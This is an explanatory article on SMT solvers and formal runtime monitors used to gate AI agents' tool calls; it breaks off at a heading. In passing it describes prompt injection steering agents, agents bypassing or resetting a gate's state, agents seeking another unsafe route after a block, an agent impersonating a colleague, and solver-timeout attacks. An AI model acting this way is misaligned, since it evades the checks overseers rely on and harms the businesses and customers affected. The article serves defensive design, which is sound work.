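# Automated reasoning and SMT solvers as runtime guardrails for AI agents

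## What an SMT solver does and where the check sits

An AI agent is a language model that acts on the world by calling tools, which are software functions that do things like cancel an airline booking or move money between accounts. Businesses have rules about when such actions are allowed. The simplest way to impose those rules on an agent is to write them into its instructions, but this relies on the model to follow them. A runtime guardrail is a separate program, or gate, that inspects each action before it runs and allows or blocks it, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model's compliance. The set of rules that the gate applies is its policy.

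Some gates use automated reasoning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that derive conclusions by logic. In 1928 David Hilbert asked whether a machine could decide, for any set of assumptions, whether a given conclusion follows. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed in 1936 that no machine can do this in general, and researchers have since looked for restricted kinds of problem that a machine can settle. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a beginners' tutorial by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), presents the SMT solver as one practical result of that search. An SMT solver takes a list of logical constraints over numbers, strings and other data and determines whether they can all be true together. Many business rules, such as a deadline or a refund limit, can be written as such constraints.

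### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so it cannot cancel a booking by itself. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, describes how an application acts on that text. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. The model's reply may then contain a tool call, a structured request with the name of a tool and values for its arguments. The developer's application runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model either makes another call or finishes with an answer.

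The gate checks a tool call after the agent requests it and before the application executes it, when the application already has a full description of the call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". If the gate rejects a call, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason in place of the result and can then try something else.

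A gate can stop only the calls that reach it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer's application usually sees those calls only after they have run, when a gate inside the application can no longer stop them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead puts its gate at a network gateway and checks each request there before the agent gets access to the tool.

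The gate also needs facts that the call does not contain. A request to cancel a reservation may carry little more than the reservation number, so the booking time has to come from a database. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate backed by machine-checked proofs. The gate guarantees that the agent cannot cause a change that the policy forbids, provided that every consequential call passes through the gate and that the gate's facts match the real state of the environment. The agent is a poor source for those facts, since it may have read a planted message claiming that the customer has already approved a transfer. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) therefore takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages.

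### From SAT to SMT

The older and simpler problem is propositional satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories: Introduction and Applications*, Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner (2011) explain the method behind most successful solvers. The solver picks a variable, guesses its value, and works out what the guess forces. If one condition reads "p or q" and p is false, q has to be true. When the guesses make some condition false, the solver goes back and tries another value. If there is no guess left to revise, the formula has no solution. The worst case remains intractable in principle, but by 2011 SAT solvers could check formulas with hundreds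 of thousands of variables.

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". A theory fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and ≤, which plain SAT does not have. The 2011 article gives a small example with two statements: *a* is not at least 3, and *a* is at least 3 or at least 5. The solver first replaces "a ≥ 3" with p and "a ≥ 5" with q, which leaves "not p, and (p or q)". The SAT part finds a solution in which p is false and q is true. A separate procedure for arithmetic then finds that no number is both below 3 and at least 5, and passes back a new constraint, "p or not q", which rules the combination out. The SAT part now finds no solution, so the original statements about *a* cannot both hold. The exchange always ends, because the formula contains finitely many comparisons and the arithmetic procedure can produce only finitely many new constraints from them.

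Solvers have procedures of this kind for whole numbers, real numbers, text strings and the fixed-width integers that computers use, among others, and a single formula can mix them. Arithmetic on whole and real numbers is exact. *Z3* (De Moura and Bjørner, 2008) introduced the Microsoft Research solver of that name, and several tools for checking agents and their policies now run on it.

A solver can give three answers. "Satisfiable" means that some assignment of values fits every constraint, and the solver can print it. Logicians call such an assignment a model, a term unrelated to language models. "Unsatisfiable" is a much stronger result because it rules out every possible combination of values, even when there are infinitely many. "Unknown" means that the solver stopped without deciding. It may have hit a time or memory limit, or its method may be incomplete for that kind of formula. Barrett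 and colleagues note, for example, that constraints that multiply integer variables together are undecidable in general, so solvers use heuristics for them. Rules with deadlines and fixed limits mostly need only addition and comparison, for which complete procedures exist.

### Proof by refutation

A policy author usually wants to know whether a property *must* hold, but a solver determines only whether a set of constraints *can* all be true together. To check whether policy P guarantees property Q, the user therefore gives the solver P and the negation of Q. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no case satisfies P and violates Q, so P entails Q. If it returns "satisfiable", the accompanying assignment is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the policy holds and the property does not.

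Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announces a tool that uses Z3 to check rules written in Google's Common Expression Language. In one example, an engineer has written the condition "port above 1024, or port at most 80", assuming that every request meets it. The example has no separate policy to assume, so the tool looks for any whole number that breaks the condition and returns port 81.

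### One cancellation, two gates

The same method can decide a single live request. Take an airline's rule on cancellations, the setting in which Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested a solver as a gate. In a simplified version, the agent may cancel a booking if and only if

(the customer booked at most 24 hours ago, or the airline cancelled) and the customer has not flown any of the flights.

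The agent calls the cancellation tool 30 hours after booking. The customer has flown nothing. Nobody has looked up whether the airline cancelled. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, operators come before the things they apply to, and the problem looks like this:

```
(declare-const hours Int)
(declare-const airline_cancelled Bool)
(declare-const flown Bool)
(declare-const allowed Bool)

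; the rule
(assert (= allowed
           (and (or (<= hours 24) airline_cancelled)
                (not flown))))
; the facts
(assert (= hours 30))
(assert (not flown))

; query 1: can the cancellation be allowed?
(push 1)
(assert allowed)
(check-sat)        ; sat, with airline_cancelled = true
(pop 1)

; query 2: can it be forbidden?
(push 1)
(assert (not allowed))
(check-sat)        ; sat, with airline_cancelled = false
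(pop 1)
```

The "push" and "pop" commands add a constraint for one query and then remove it. Both queries are satisfiable. The rule allows the call if the airline cancelled and forbids it otherwise.

A satisfiability gate runs query 1 and permits the call whenever the answer is "satisfiable". It permits this cancellation because the solver can assume an airline cancellation that may never have happened. An entailment gate runs query 2 and permits the call only when the answer is "unsatisfiable", meaning that the facts rule out every case in which the call is forbidden. It blocks this cancellation, even though it uses the same rule, facts and solver as the satisfiability gate. A useful description of a guardrail therefore needs to specify which query the solver runs, not just that it checks every call.

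The gates also differ in some less obvious cases:

| Facts available | Query 1: can it be allowed? | Query 2: can it be forbidden? | Satisfiability gate | Entailment gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours, nothing flown, airline unknown | sat | sat | permits | blocks |
| 30 hours, nothing flown, airline did not cancel | unsat | sat | blocks | blocks |
| 10 hours, nothing flown, airline unknown | sat | unsat | permits | permits |
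| 30 hours, one flight flown, airline unknown | unsat | sat | blocks | blocks |
| Records contradict each other | unsat | unsat | blocks | permits |

In the ten-hour case, the entailment gate permits the call even though a fact is missing, because the missing fact would not change the result. This is an advantage over a program that stops whenever a field is empty. In the bottom row, one database lists the airline as having cancelled and another lists it as not having cancelled. No assignment fits both, so every query is unsatisfiable, and an entailment gate that runs only query 2 will permit the cancellation. To prevent this, the gate needs to check first that the facts and rules are consistent. The answer "unknown" can also lead to a wrong permit, since a gate that blocks only when query 1 returns "unsatisfiable" will permit any call on which the solver times out.

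AWS sells a service that distinguishes these cases. It checks the text of a model's answers, which language models first translate into logic, rather than tool calls, but the logic is the same. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* defines VALID as entailment, meaning that the claims cannot be false given the policy and the premises. SATISFIABLE means that the claims could be true or false, IMPOSSIBLE means that the premises or rules are contradictory, and TOO_COMPLEX means that the input is too large to process. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives an example about parental leave. The policy requires a year of service and a form, and the model tells an employee with two years of service that they qualify. The answer does not mention the form, so the result is SATISFIABLE rather than VALID. The service then returns one scenario in which the claim is true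 and another in which it is false, so that the developer can compare them and find the missing condition. In the airline example, the scenarios would differ in whether the airline cancelled, and the sensible next step would be to look that up.

Say that the agent looks it up and the airline did not cancel. Query 1 is now unsatisfiable, and the solver can supply an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that already contradict one another. Here a smallest core has four members:

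- the cancellation rule
- the customer booked 30 hours ago
- the airline did not cancel
- the cancellation is allowed

The list omits the fact that the customer has flown nothing, because that fact plays no part in the conflict. An agent that receives this list can tell the customer why the request failed and has no reason to recheck the flight records. Barrett and colleagues warn that a solver does not guarantee the smallest possible core, so a core may include an irrelevant fact. In Z3, a core contains only labels that the programmer has attached to constraints, as Bjørner (2025) shows in *Programming Z3*, so a constraint without a label will be missing from the explanation even if it caused the block.

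The words "if and only if" also matter. If the person who formalizes the rule writes only that a recent booking *may* be cancelled, nothing in the logic forbids cancelling an old one, so the satisfiability gate will permit it. This is one of several errors people can make when translating written rules into logic.

### When a solver is needed

Once every variable in the cancellation rule has a value, the two gates always agree, and neither needs a solver because there is nothing left to search for. At 30 hours, with no airline cancellation and nothing flown, the rule reduces to "(false or false) and true", which any programming language can evaluate.

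Several systems described as "verified" do this at runtime. In LEANGUARD, Sankar and colleagues write policies in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean checks the proofs when the developers build the policy, and on each call the gate only evaluates compiled rules. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More*, one of which covers eligibility for cancellation, are plain functions with no proof behind them. The two designs handle errors differently. LEANGUARD denies a call if a relevant fact is missing or malformed, so that a gap in the evidence can never result in permission. Under that rule, a missing airline record would block even the ten-hour cancellation that an entailment gate permits. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the call goes ahead if a gate crashes, so that a bug in the gate does not block legitimate work.

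Before deployment there is no request yet, so every variable is open. The airline might want to check that nobody who has flown part of a trip can ever cancel it. Its engineers would give the solver the rule, "allowed" and "flown", with no other facts. The solver would return "unsatisfiable", which means that no such cancellation is allowed, whatever the booking time and whatever the airline did. If they tested the claim that every permitted cancellation comes within 24 hours of booking, the solver would return a counterexample, such as a booking made 25 hours ago for a flight the airline cancelled. A person would then have to decide whether the rule or the claim is wrong.

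Google gives an example closer to real infrastructure. A policy decides which software may enter production, and it is meant to admit only software backed by an approval or an administrator. A misplaced first condition admits any privileged software bound for production. The tool prints a request that exploits this error, in which the software is privileged and in production, there is no approval, and the requester belongs to no groups. If a suspected fault depends on a custom function that the tool has no logical definition for, it reports "Inconclusive" instead of raising an alarm. This kind of proof can be slow because no customer is waiting, but it covers only the policy. It offers no protection if the booking time in the database is wrong on the day.

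Some products combine a proof about the policy with ordinary evaluation of each request. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a runtime for agents, has a supervisor that checks outgoing requests as they happen and a separate "policy prover" that examines the permissions themselves. The prover either establishes that the permissions stay within a boundary or finds a specific action that exceeds it. AWS designed its policy language, Cedar, so that automated reasoning can analyze the rules, and it says its gateway applies those same rules to each request. Some policy checks don't need a solver. *NOMOS* keeps its rules simple enough that checking a rule file only requires comparing sets of names, which takes milliseconds.

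The remaining case is a live request with something missing, as in the 30-hour cancellation, where a solver does work at runtime that simple evaluation cannot. The missing piece may be a value or a later step. A rule such as "identity check before refund" depends only on past events, so a gate can evaluate it on the recorded history. LEANGUARD does this with operators for what held at the previous event, what happened at least once, and what has held ever since some event. But a rule that every hold on a seat must end in payment or release depends on later events. When the agent places the hold, neither has happened, so a gate can check at most whether some continuation would still satisfy the rule. Other designs intervene earlier. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), for example, applies rules about order and state while the model is still generating the tool call.

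### A language model as judge

The main alternative to using a solver is to have a second language model read each call and decide whether it looks acceptable. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this in its "auto mode". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions where one permission prompt had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

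That is a large improvement on people clicking through prompts, and nobody had to write a formal rule for each kind of shell command to get it. But the 89% is a success rate on one set of commands, about one in nine of which still got past the judge, and Anthropic says the method does not eliminate risk. Given complete facts, a judge would probably apply the cancellation rule correctly, though a line of code does that with less computation and gives the same answer every time. A judge could also look for holes in a policy, but finding none would not prove there are none. When the airline's part in the 30-hour cancellation is unknown, a judge may take the customer's word for it, whereas the solver's two answers show that somebody has to check.

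## The argument for checking actions with logic, and what theory says a check can enforce

A gate takes work to build, and it will sometimes block legitimate actions. The argument for building one anyway has four premises: models follow instructions only most of the time, small error rates compound over long runs, people cannot review every step, and a rule enforced outside the model holds no matter what anyone prompts the model to do.

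An instruction in a prompt makes a forbidden call less likely but doesn't rule it out. The same request can lead to a permitted call on one run and a forbidden one on the next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark of 2,000 safety cases on which none of 16 popular agents scored above 60%. Current models probably do better. The argument for checking each call holds at any failure rate above zero, though the rate affects whether a check is worth adding.

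Most organizations have a person check each step an agent takes, according to *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026). At thirty seconds a step, one person would need more than eight hours to review a run of 1,000 steps. Reviewers' attention also fades. In Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, paid testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

The premise about persuasion concerns instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or document for the agent to read. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which such instructions succeeded in 24% of 1,054 cases against an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. A gate that compares a refund with a limit makes the same comparison whether or not the agent has read something misleading. But the gate protects only against persuasion that ends in a forbidden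 call. If the rules let the agent email any customer, and a planted message gets it to email the wrong one, the gate will let the email through.

### The compounding arithmetic

In December 2026, Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, gave an example of how errors compound when he announced AWS Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions with automated reasoning. Mzekandaba reports him as saying that an agent that gets 0.1% of its steps wrong has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. If the steps are independent, the chance is actually 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

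Now suppose that a gate stops nine tenths of the errors. The rate of unblocked errors falls to 0.01% per step, and 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 90%. Other assumptions give these results:

| Share of errors the gate stops | 1,000-step runs with no unblocked error | 10,000-step runs with no unblocked error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

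A gate that stops 90% of errors therefore allows runs ten times as long at the same risk. But a run with no unblocked error may still fail to finish its task. With the 90% gate, about 37% of the 1,000-step runs contain no error, 9.5% have an error that gets through, and the other 54% contain at least one error but have all their errors blocked. Whether those last runs succeed depends on what the agent does after a block. If it always finds a correct way forward, about 90% of all tasks succeed. If it recovers from half of its blocks, about 58% do. If it gives up at the first block, the success rate is 37%, the same as without a gate, and the only benefit is that some runs that would have caused harm end unfinished instead. Dantas and colleagues report one study in which agents often responded to a block by finding another unsafe route.

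The same calculation applies to the gate's own errors. If it wrongly blocks one correct call in 1,000, about 63% of 1,000-step runs will include at least one wrongful block.

The assumption of independent steps needs more care. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the same formula and states that it assumes a constant error rate, independent steps and no self-correction. The paper then tests models on a task where the error rate is not constant. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked it to keep a running total as words arrived. Most models got the first step right almost every time. The more wrong totals the researchers planted earlier in the conversation, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect.

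This contagion does not change the 37%, which is the chance that no error occurs, because it starts only after a first error. It could lower the 90%, because a gate stops the call but leaves the mistake in the conversation, and the calculation assumes that the next step is as reliable as if nothing had happened. Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, an early coding agent. Its edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that drop may be because difficult edits fail more often.

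Errors also cluster by task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task, which would give it a half-life. He has since withdrawn the idea because later data suggested that the risk falls as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that such data cannot show whether the risk falls within each task, because combining tasks that each have a constant risk also produces a curve that looks like falling risk if some tasks are much harder than others. Repeated runs do show that tasks differ. In data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task agents can complete, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

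Clustering makes the 37% estimate too low. Suppose half of all tasks produce no errors and the other half produce errors at 0.2% per step. The average is still 0.1%, but about 57% of 1,000-step runs would be error-free. Task length has the opposite effect. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps shared by the short and long versions. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and Garman's figure should be treated the same way.

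The sum also treats any error as fatal, although an agent may notice a mistake and fix it. Wang and colleagues show how much this matters with made-up numbers. An agent has a 3% chance per step of entering a bad state, and from there a 5% chance per step of failing for good. If it never recovers, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of recovering from the bad state, about 60% do. In practice the chance of recovery may be low. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake while it could still be corrected, but in 88% of these cases the agent did nothing about it. But because all 95 runs failed, the sample leaves out runs in which an agent caught its mistake in time.

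Finally, many errors break no rule that anyone would have written in advance. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A rule against editing user accounts would have stopped the renaming. But the message was an ordinary call with the wrong recipient, and waiting involves no call to check. Most of the faults in the 95 runs were wrong decisions or invented facts about the task. The great majority of those runs were attempts to answer research questions, where there are few rules to break, so a gate would probably catch a larger share of errors at a refund desk. A checker would need a mathematical model of the world the agent acts on to catch a permitted call with harmful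 consequences, and some safety researchers have proposed building such a model.

### The reference monitor

The idea of an outside check on every action goes back to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of an expert panel on how to do this safely. The panel worried most about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs. Its answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

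- nobody can tamper with it
- it runs on every access
- it is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

An agent is in a similar position to the malicious user's program. It acts with somebody's real permissions, and whoever wrote the last document it read may control its behavior. If the agent has a command line that can reach the payment system directly, it can bypass a gate on the refund tool. If the gate keeps its count of past refunds in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can reset the count.

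Anderson uses GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, to show why a monitor's size matters. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

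The guardrails now in use have trouble meeting the size condition. A language model acting as a judge can check every action and be kept out of the agent's reach, but nobody can completely analyze its billions of parameters. An SMT solver follows exact rules, but it is also a large program and can contain bugs. Using the solver only to analyze the policy in advance avoids relying on it at runtime. Another option is to use a solver that can output a proof with each "unsatisfiable" answer, which a much smaller program can check.

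The concept also assumes that the system has correctly identified every user, as Anderson points out. This is easy to get wrong with an agent. A refund request may reach the payment system identified only as coming from "the support agent", so the gate has to find out which customer is asking and whether the money would go to that customer.

### Traces, safety and liveness

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every rule. Some rules, such as a limit of $100 per refund, apply to a single call. An agent can obey that limit and still pay out $540 in six refunds of $90. To prevent this, the gate needs a rule about the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and their results. Checking a temporal rule, which concerns order or timing (such as "identity check before refund"), also requires the trace.

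Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program step by step and halt it before a forbidden step. He describes such monitors as automata, machines that move between states as they read each action. His simplest example forbids sending messages after reading a file:

```
State "nothing read"   (start here)
    read a file     ->  move to "file read"
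    anything else   ->  stay

State "file read"
    send a message  ->  no move available: halt
    anything else   ->  stay
```

The monitor doesn't need to store the whole trace, because the current state holds all the past information this rule depends on. To enforce a daily refund limit, it would also need to keep a running total.

A monitor of this kind sees one trace, knows only the past, and must object after finitely many steps if it objects at all. Schneider proves that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, rules saying that something bad never happens. Write σ for a trace, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and P for the rule. P is a safety property if, for every trace σ that violates it,

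there is a step i such that σ[..i] followed by any continuation τ also violates P.

Every violation has a bad prefix, an opening sequence of actions that no later action can repair. For the rule "identity check before refund", the bad prefix ends at the first refund without a check, which the gate can detect and block.

By contrast, the rule that every customer who pays eventually receives a ticket is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen at some point. However long the customer has waited, the ticket may still come, so there is no bad prefix for the gate to detect. Schneider gives a similar case of a seller and a paying customer. After the payment, a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing. An agent can likewise stop after taking the payment, and blocking its other actions will not produce the ticket.

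Engineers can often replace a liveness rule with a safety rule that is nearly as useful. For example, they can replace "every seat hold ends in payment or release", which has no bad prefix, with "the agent may not close the session while a seat hold is open", which has one. An agent that crashes with the session open will still leave the seat on hold. Adding a deadline also turns liveness into safety, but the gate has to control whatever the deadline counts. It can enforce "within ten actions" by stopping the agent before it takes an eleventh, but it cannot enforce "within ten minutes", because time passes even when the agent is blocked.

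Some rules fall outside both categories. One example is the rule that a customer's medical file must not influence the emails an agent writes. Checking this rule requires comparing an email with what the agent would have written if the file had been different, and a single trace doesn't contain that information. A gate can instead enforce Schneider's stricter rule that the agent sends no messages after reading the file. This prevents every violation of the original rule but also blocks harmless messages. A rule can even be so strict that the agent can do nothing useful. In the extreme case, a monitor that blocks every action enforces every safety property. Schneider's result also implies that several monitors in a row enforce all of their rules together, so a company can add a gate for each new rule without weakening the old ones.

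All of this concerns the formal rule, which may differ from what its author meant. Garman told his audience that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation", but Schneider had already explained why a proof cannot guarantee that. His automaton prevents messages only if it recognizes every way of sending one. An agent might leak data by uploading a file to a shared folder or opening a web address that contains the data. If the gate doesn't count these actions as messages, it will allow them while still enforcing its rule perfectly.

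### Monitors that change what the agent does

The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* lets the agent continue after it blocks an action. According to Schneider, a monitor that can do this can enforce no more rules than one that only halts the program. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes more powerful monitors. A suppression automaton can drop an action without stopping the program, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. For example, if an agent requests a refund without checking the customer's identity, a gate that can insert actions could run the check itself.

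Ligatti and colleagues hold monitors to two standards. Soundness means everything the monitor allows through obeys the rule. Transparency means the monitor does not change the meaning of a run that already obeyed the rule. A monitor that blocks everything is sound but not transparent.

How much the extra powers add depends on timing. If each lawful action must go through before the program takes its next step, and the program may attempt actions in any order, then edit automata can enforce exactly the safety properties, which the simplest halting monitor can already enforce. This case is common in interactive software, where a program needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. Most agents work this way too. For example, an agent that has asked for a fare can't decide what to book until it sees the price.

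A monitor can enforce more policies if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes an edit automaton, which appears to carry out each action but actually holds it back. Once the held actions form a sequence the policy allows, the automaton releases them together. Databases do something similar with transactions. Suppose an agent moves money between two internal accounts, and every debit must have a matching credit. A halting monitor must allow or block the debit before there is any way to tell whether the credit will follow. An edit automaton can hold the debit until the agent requests the credit, then release both. It can also enforce a rule that an agent which does anything must eventually write an audit entry, by holding all of the agent's actions until it writes the entry.

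This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when it passes through infinitely many points at which everything so far is lawful, so the monitor always reaches another point where it can release the actions it is holding. Not every liveness property qualifies. Suppose an agent always places a new seat hold before it gives up the last one. Each hold ends properly, but at least one is always open, so the monitor would never release any actions.

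A monitor can enforce less when actions have effects outside its control. In the 2005 paper's example, a monitor cannot hold back an email until it sees what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Delaying a seat hold causes the same problem, because the seat stays unreserved and another customer may buy it. Delay works for draft documents, file changes and entries in a company's own database. A gate is also limited in which actions it can insert. It can look up an identity record, but it cannot supply a password that only the customer knows.

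### What a program can decide

A rule can have a recognizable bad prefix and still be unenforceable, because the gate has to compute whether the prefix is bad. Ligatti and colleagues make this an explicit condition in 2005: a halting monitor can enforce a safety property only if some program can determine, for every finite trace, whether the trace obeys it. A problem is decidable if one procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer on every input after finitely many steps. Conditions that agents' policies might contain differ in this respect:

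| Kind of condition | Example | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | past refunds + this refund ≤ 500 | Yes |
| Multiplication of unknown whole numbers | seats × price ≤ budget, with seats and price both open | Not in general |
| Text strings | the file path starts with "/public/" | Depends on the operations allowed |
| Arbitrary programs | this script never deletes a customer record | No |

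Linear arithmetic allows addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that such statements about whole numbers are decidable. Deciding them can still take a very long time in the worst case, but most business rules are short.

A solver can't always settle rules that multiply unknown whole numbers together. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. This limit doesn't affect a live request whose values are all known. When the agent asks for 3 seats at $200 each, the gate only has to multiply two known numbers. The problem arises when engineers analyze the policy in advance, with seats and price both unknown, or when a request arrives with several values missing. Even then, limiting each value to a range helps.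 With 1 to 9 seats and a price in whole dollars up to $10,000, there are only 90,000 combinations, and a solver can check them all.

String conditions are harder to classify. Checking that a known path starts with "/public/" is easy, but "/public/../private/salaries" passes that check and leads outside the public folder. A rule that catches this has to describe how the computer simplifies paths, and other rules may compare lengths, replace text or convert strings to numbers. Some combinations of these operations are undecidable, and others are decidable but slow. A policy author can often avoid the problem by having the agent choose from a list of approved folders, so that the solver never has to process a free-form path.

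A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 implies that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program will behave in a given way when it runs, if some programs behave that way and others don't. For example, a script might run a harmless program Q and then delete a customer record. The script deletes the record only if Q finishes. A gate that could always tell in advance whether a script deletes a record could therefore tell whether any given Q finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

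The theorem rules out a perfect prediction of what a script will do, but a gate doesn't always need one. It can reject all scripts, or accept only those in a restricted language that it can analyze. It can also let the script run and check each attempt to delete something as it happens. The gate then has to determine whether the next action would complete a bad prefix, which is usually easy to compute. The drawback is that the gate may stop the script after it has already made other changes.

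### When the solver answers "unknown"

Because of these limits, and because a customer is waiting, a gate needs a rule for when the solver times out or stops without an answer. The gate can block or permit the call, and each choice has drawbacks.

Blocking a call when the solver returns "unknown" preserves the guarantee. The gate then permits only calls it has proved comply with the written rule. This amounts to enforcing a stricter rule, which by Schneider's argument never lets a violation through. However, most of the calls blocked this way will be ones the written rule allows, and if one call in 1,000 returns "unknown", about 63% of 1,000-step runs will be blocked at least once.

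Permitting undecided calls seems to do little harm by comparison, provided they are no more likely to be wrong than other calls. If one call in 1,000 is wrong, then only about one 1,000-step run in 1,000 will contain an error that got through this way. But undecided calls may well be worse than others, because an attacker who knows that the gate permits calls on a timeout can look for inputs that slow the solver down, such as a very long string checked against a complicated pattern. The solver would then time out on the very calls that the gate should block, and the gate could no longer guarantee anything.

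For payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, the gate should therefore block on "unknown". It should also tell the agent that the check was inconclusive, not that the action is forbidden. An agent should give up or change its plan after a prohibition, but after an "unknown" it can look up a missing value or split a large request into smaller ones, and either may make the problem easy. If that fails, the gate can refer the call to a person. People can review one call in 1,000 with some care. For a lookup in public data, permitting on "unknown" may be reasonable, since a mistake would do little damage.

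Blocking an action can also cause harm. If an agent is trying to freeze an account during a fraud, each minute of delay costs money. Safety rules about the agent's actions can't capture that loss, because it comes from an action that didn't happen. Such calls need rules simple enough for the gate to always decide in time.

If the gate measures its time limit in seconds, the same request may pass on a quiet server and fail on a busy one, which undermines the claim that the gate treats equal cases equally. Some solvers, including Z3, can instead limit the amount of computation, which makes the result easier to reproduce.

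### Proof and measurement

A proof gives a stronger result than the compounding arithmetic suggests. If the gate checks every call, its facts are right and nobody can tamper with it, violations of an enforceable rule fall to zero, not to a tenth, however long the run. The "nine tenths" in the arithmetic is the share of an agent's errors that break some rule in the policy. That share can't be proved, because it depends on the job, the model and how much of the job the policy covers, so researchers have to measure it. They also have to measure how often a formal rule means what its author intended, and how many tasks an agent finishes after a block.

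Testing cannot replace proof. Anderson observed that when the teams the military hired to break into its computers found a flaw, the system was insecure, but when they found none, its security was still unknown. The measurements that agents need are still at an early stage. Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims about specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, and gave seven of them the lowest available rating.

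## Solver checks on cloud access policies

The longest record of solvers checking permissions comes from cloud computing, where companies rent storage and computing power from providers such as AWS and Microsoft. Anyone on the internet can send a request to a cloud provider, and a written policy determines which requests succeed. One careless wildcard in such a policy can expose a company's files to everyone. Microsoft has used a solver to check its network rules since 2013, according to *Validating datacenters at scale*. By 2018, AWS was running one on access policies millions of times a day. At both companies, the solver checks the policies, while simpler and faster mechanisms decide each live request.

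### What an access policy contains

AWS customers write their policies in the language of its Identity and Access Management service, IAM. A policy is a list of statements. As Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018), a statement has up to five parts:

- the effect, which is "allow" or "deny"
- the principal, meaning the user, account or service that makes the request
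- the action, such as reading a file
- the resource, such as the file itself
- an optional condition, such as a requirement that the request come from a certain network.

When a request arrives, AWS records who is asking, what they want to do and to which resource. The record also includes details such as the sender's IP address. AWS grants access if at least one "allow" statement matches this record and no "deny" statement does. The order of the statements doesn't matter. If no statement matches, AWS refuses the request, a convention called deny by default.

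Backes and colleagues give two policies for the files of a university course, CS240. The files are in S3, AWS's storage service, which keeps them in containers called buckets. Suppose that a lecturer replaces the first policy with the second:

```
OLD POLICY
allow   students   getObject   cs240/Exam.pdf
allow   tas        getObject   cs240/Exam.pdf, cs240/Answer.pdf

NEW POLICY
allow   *          getObject   cs240/*
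deny    students   getObject   cs240/Answer.pdf
```

The action "getObject" reads a file, "tas" refers to the teaching assistants, and the asterisk stands for any text. The new policy looks reasonable at first because it still keeps students from accessing the answers.

### Comparing two policies

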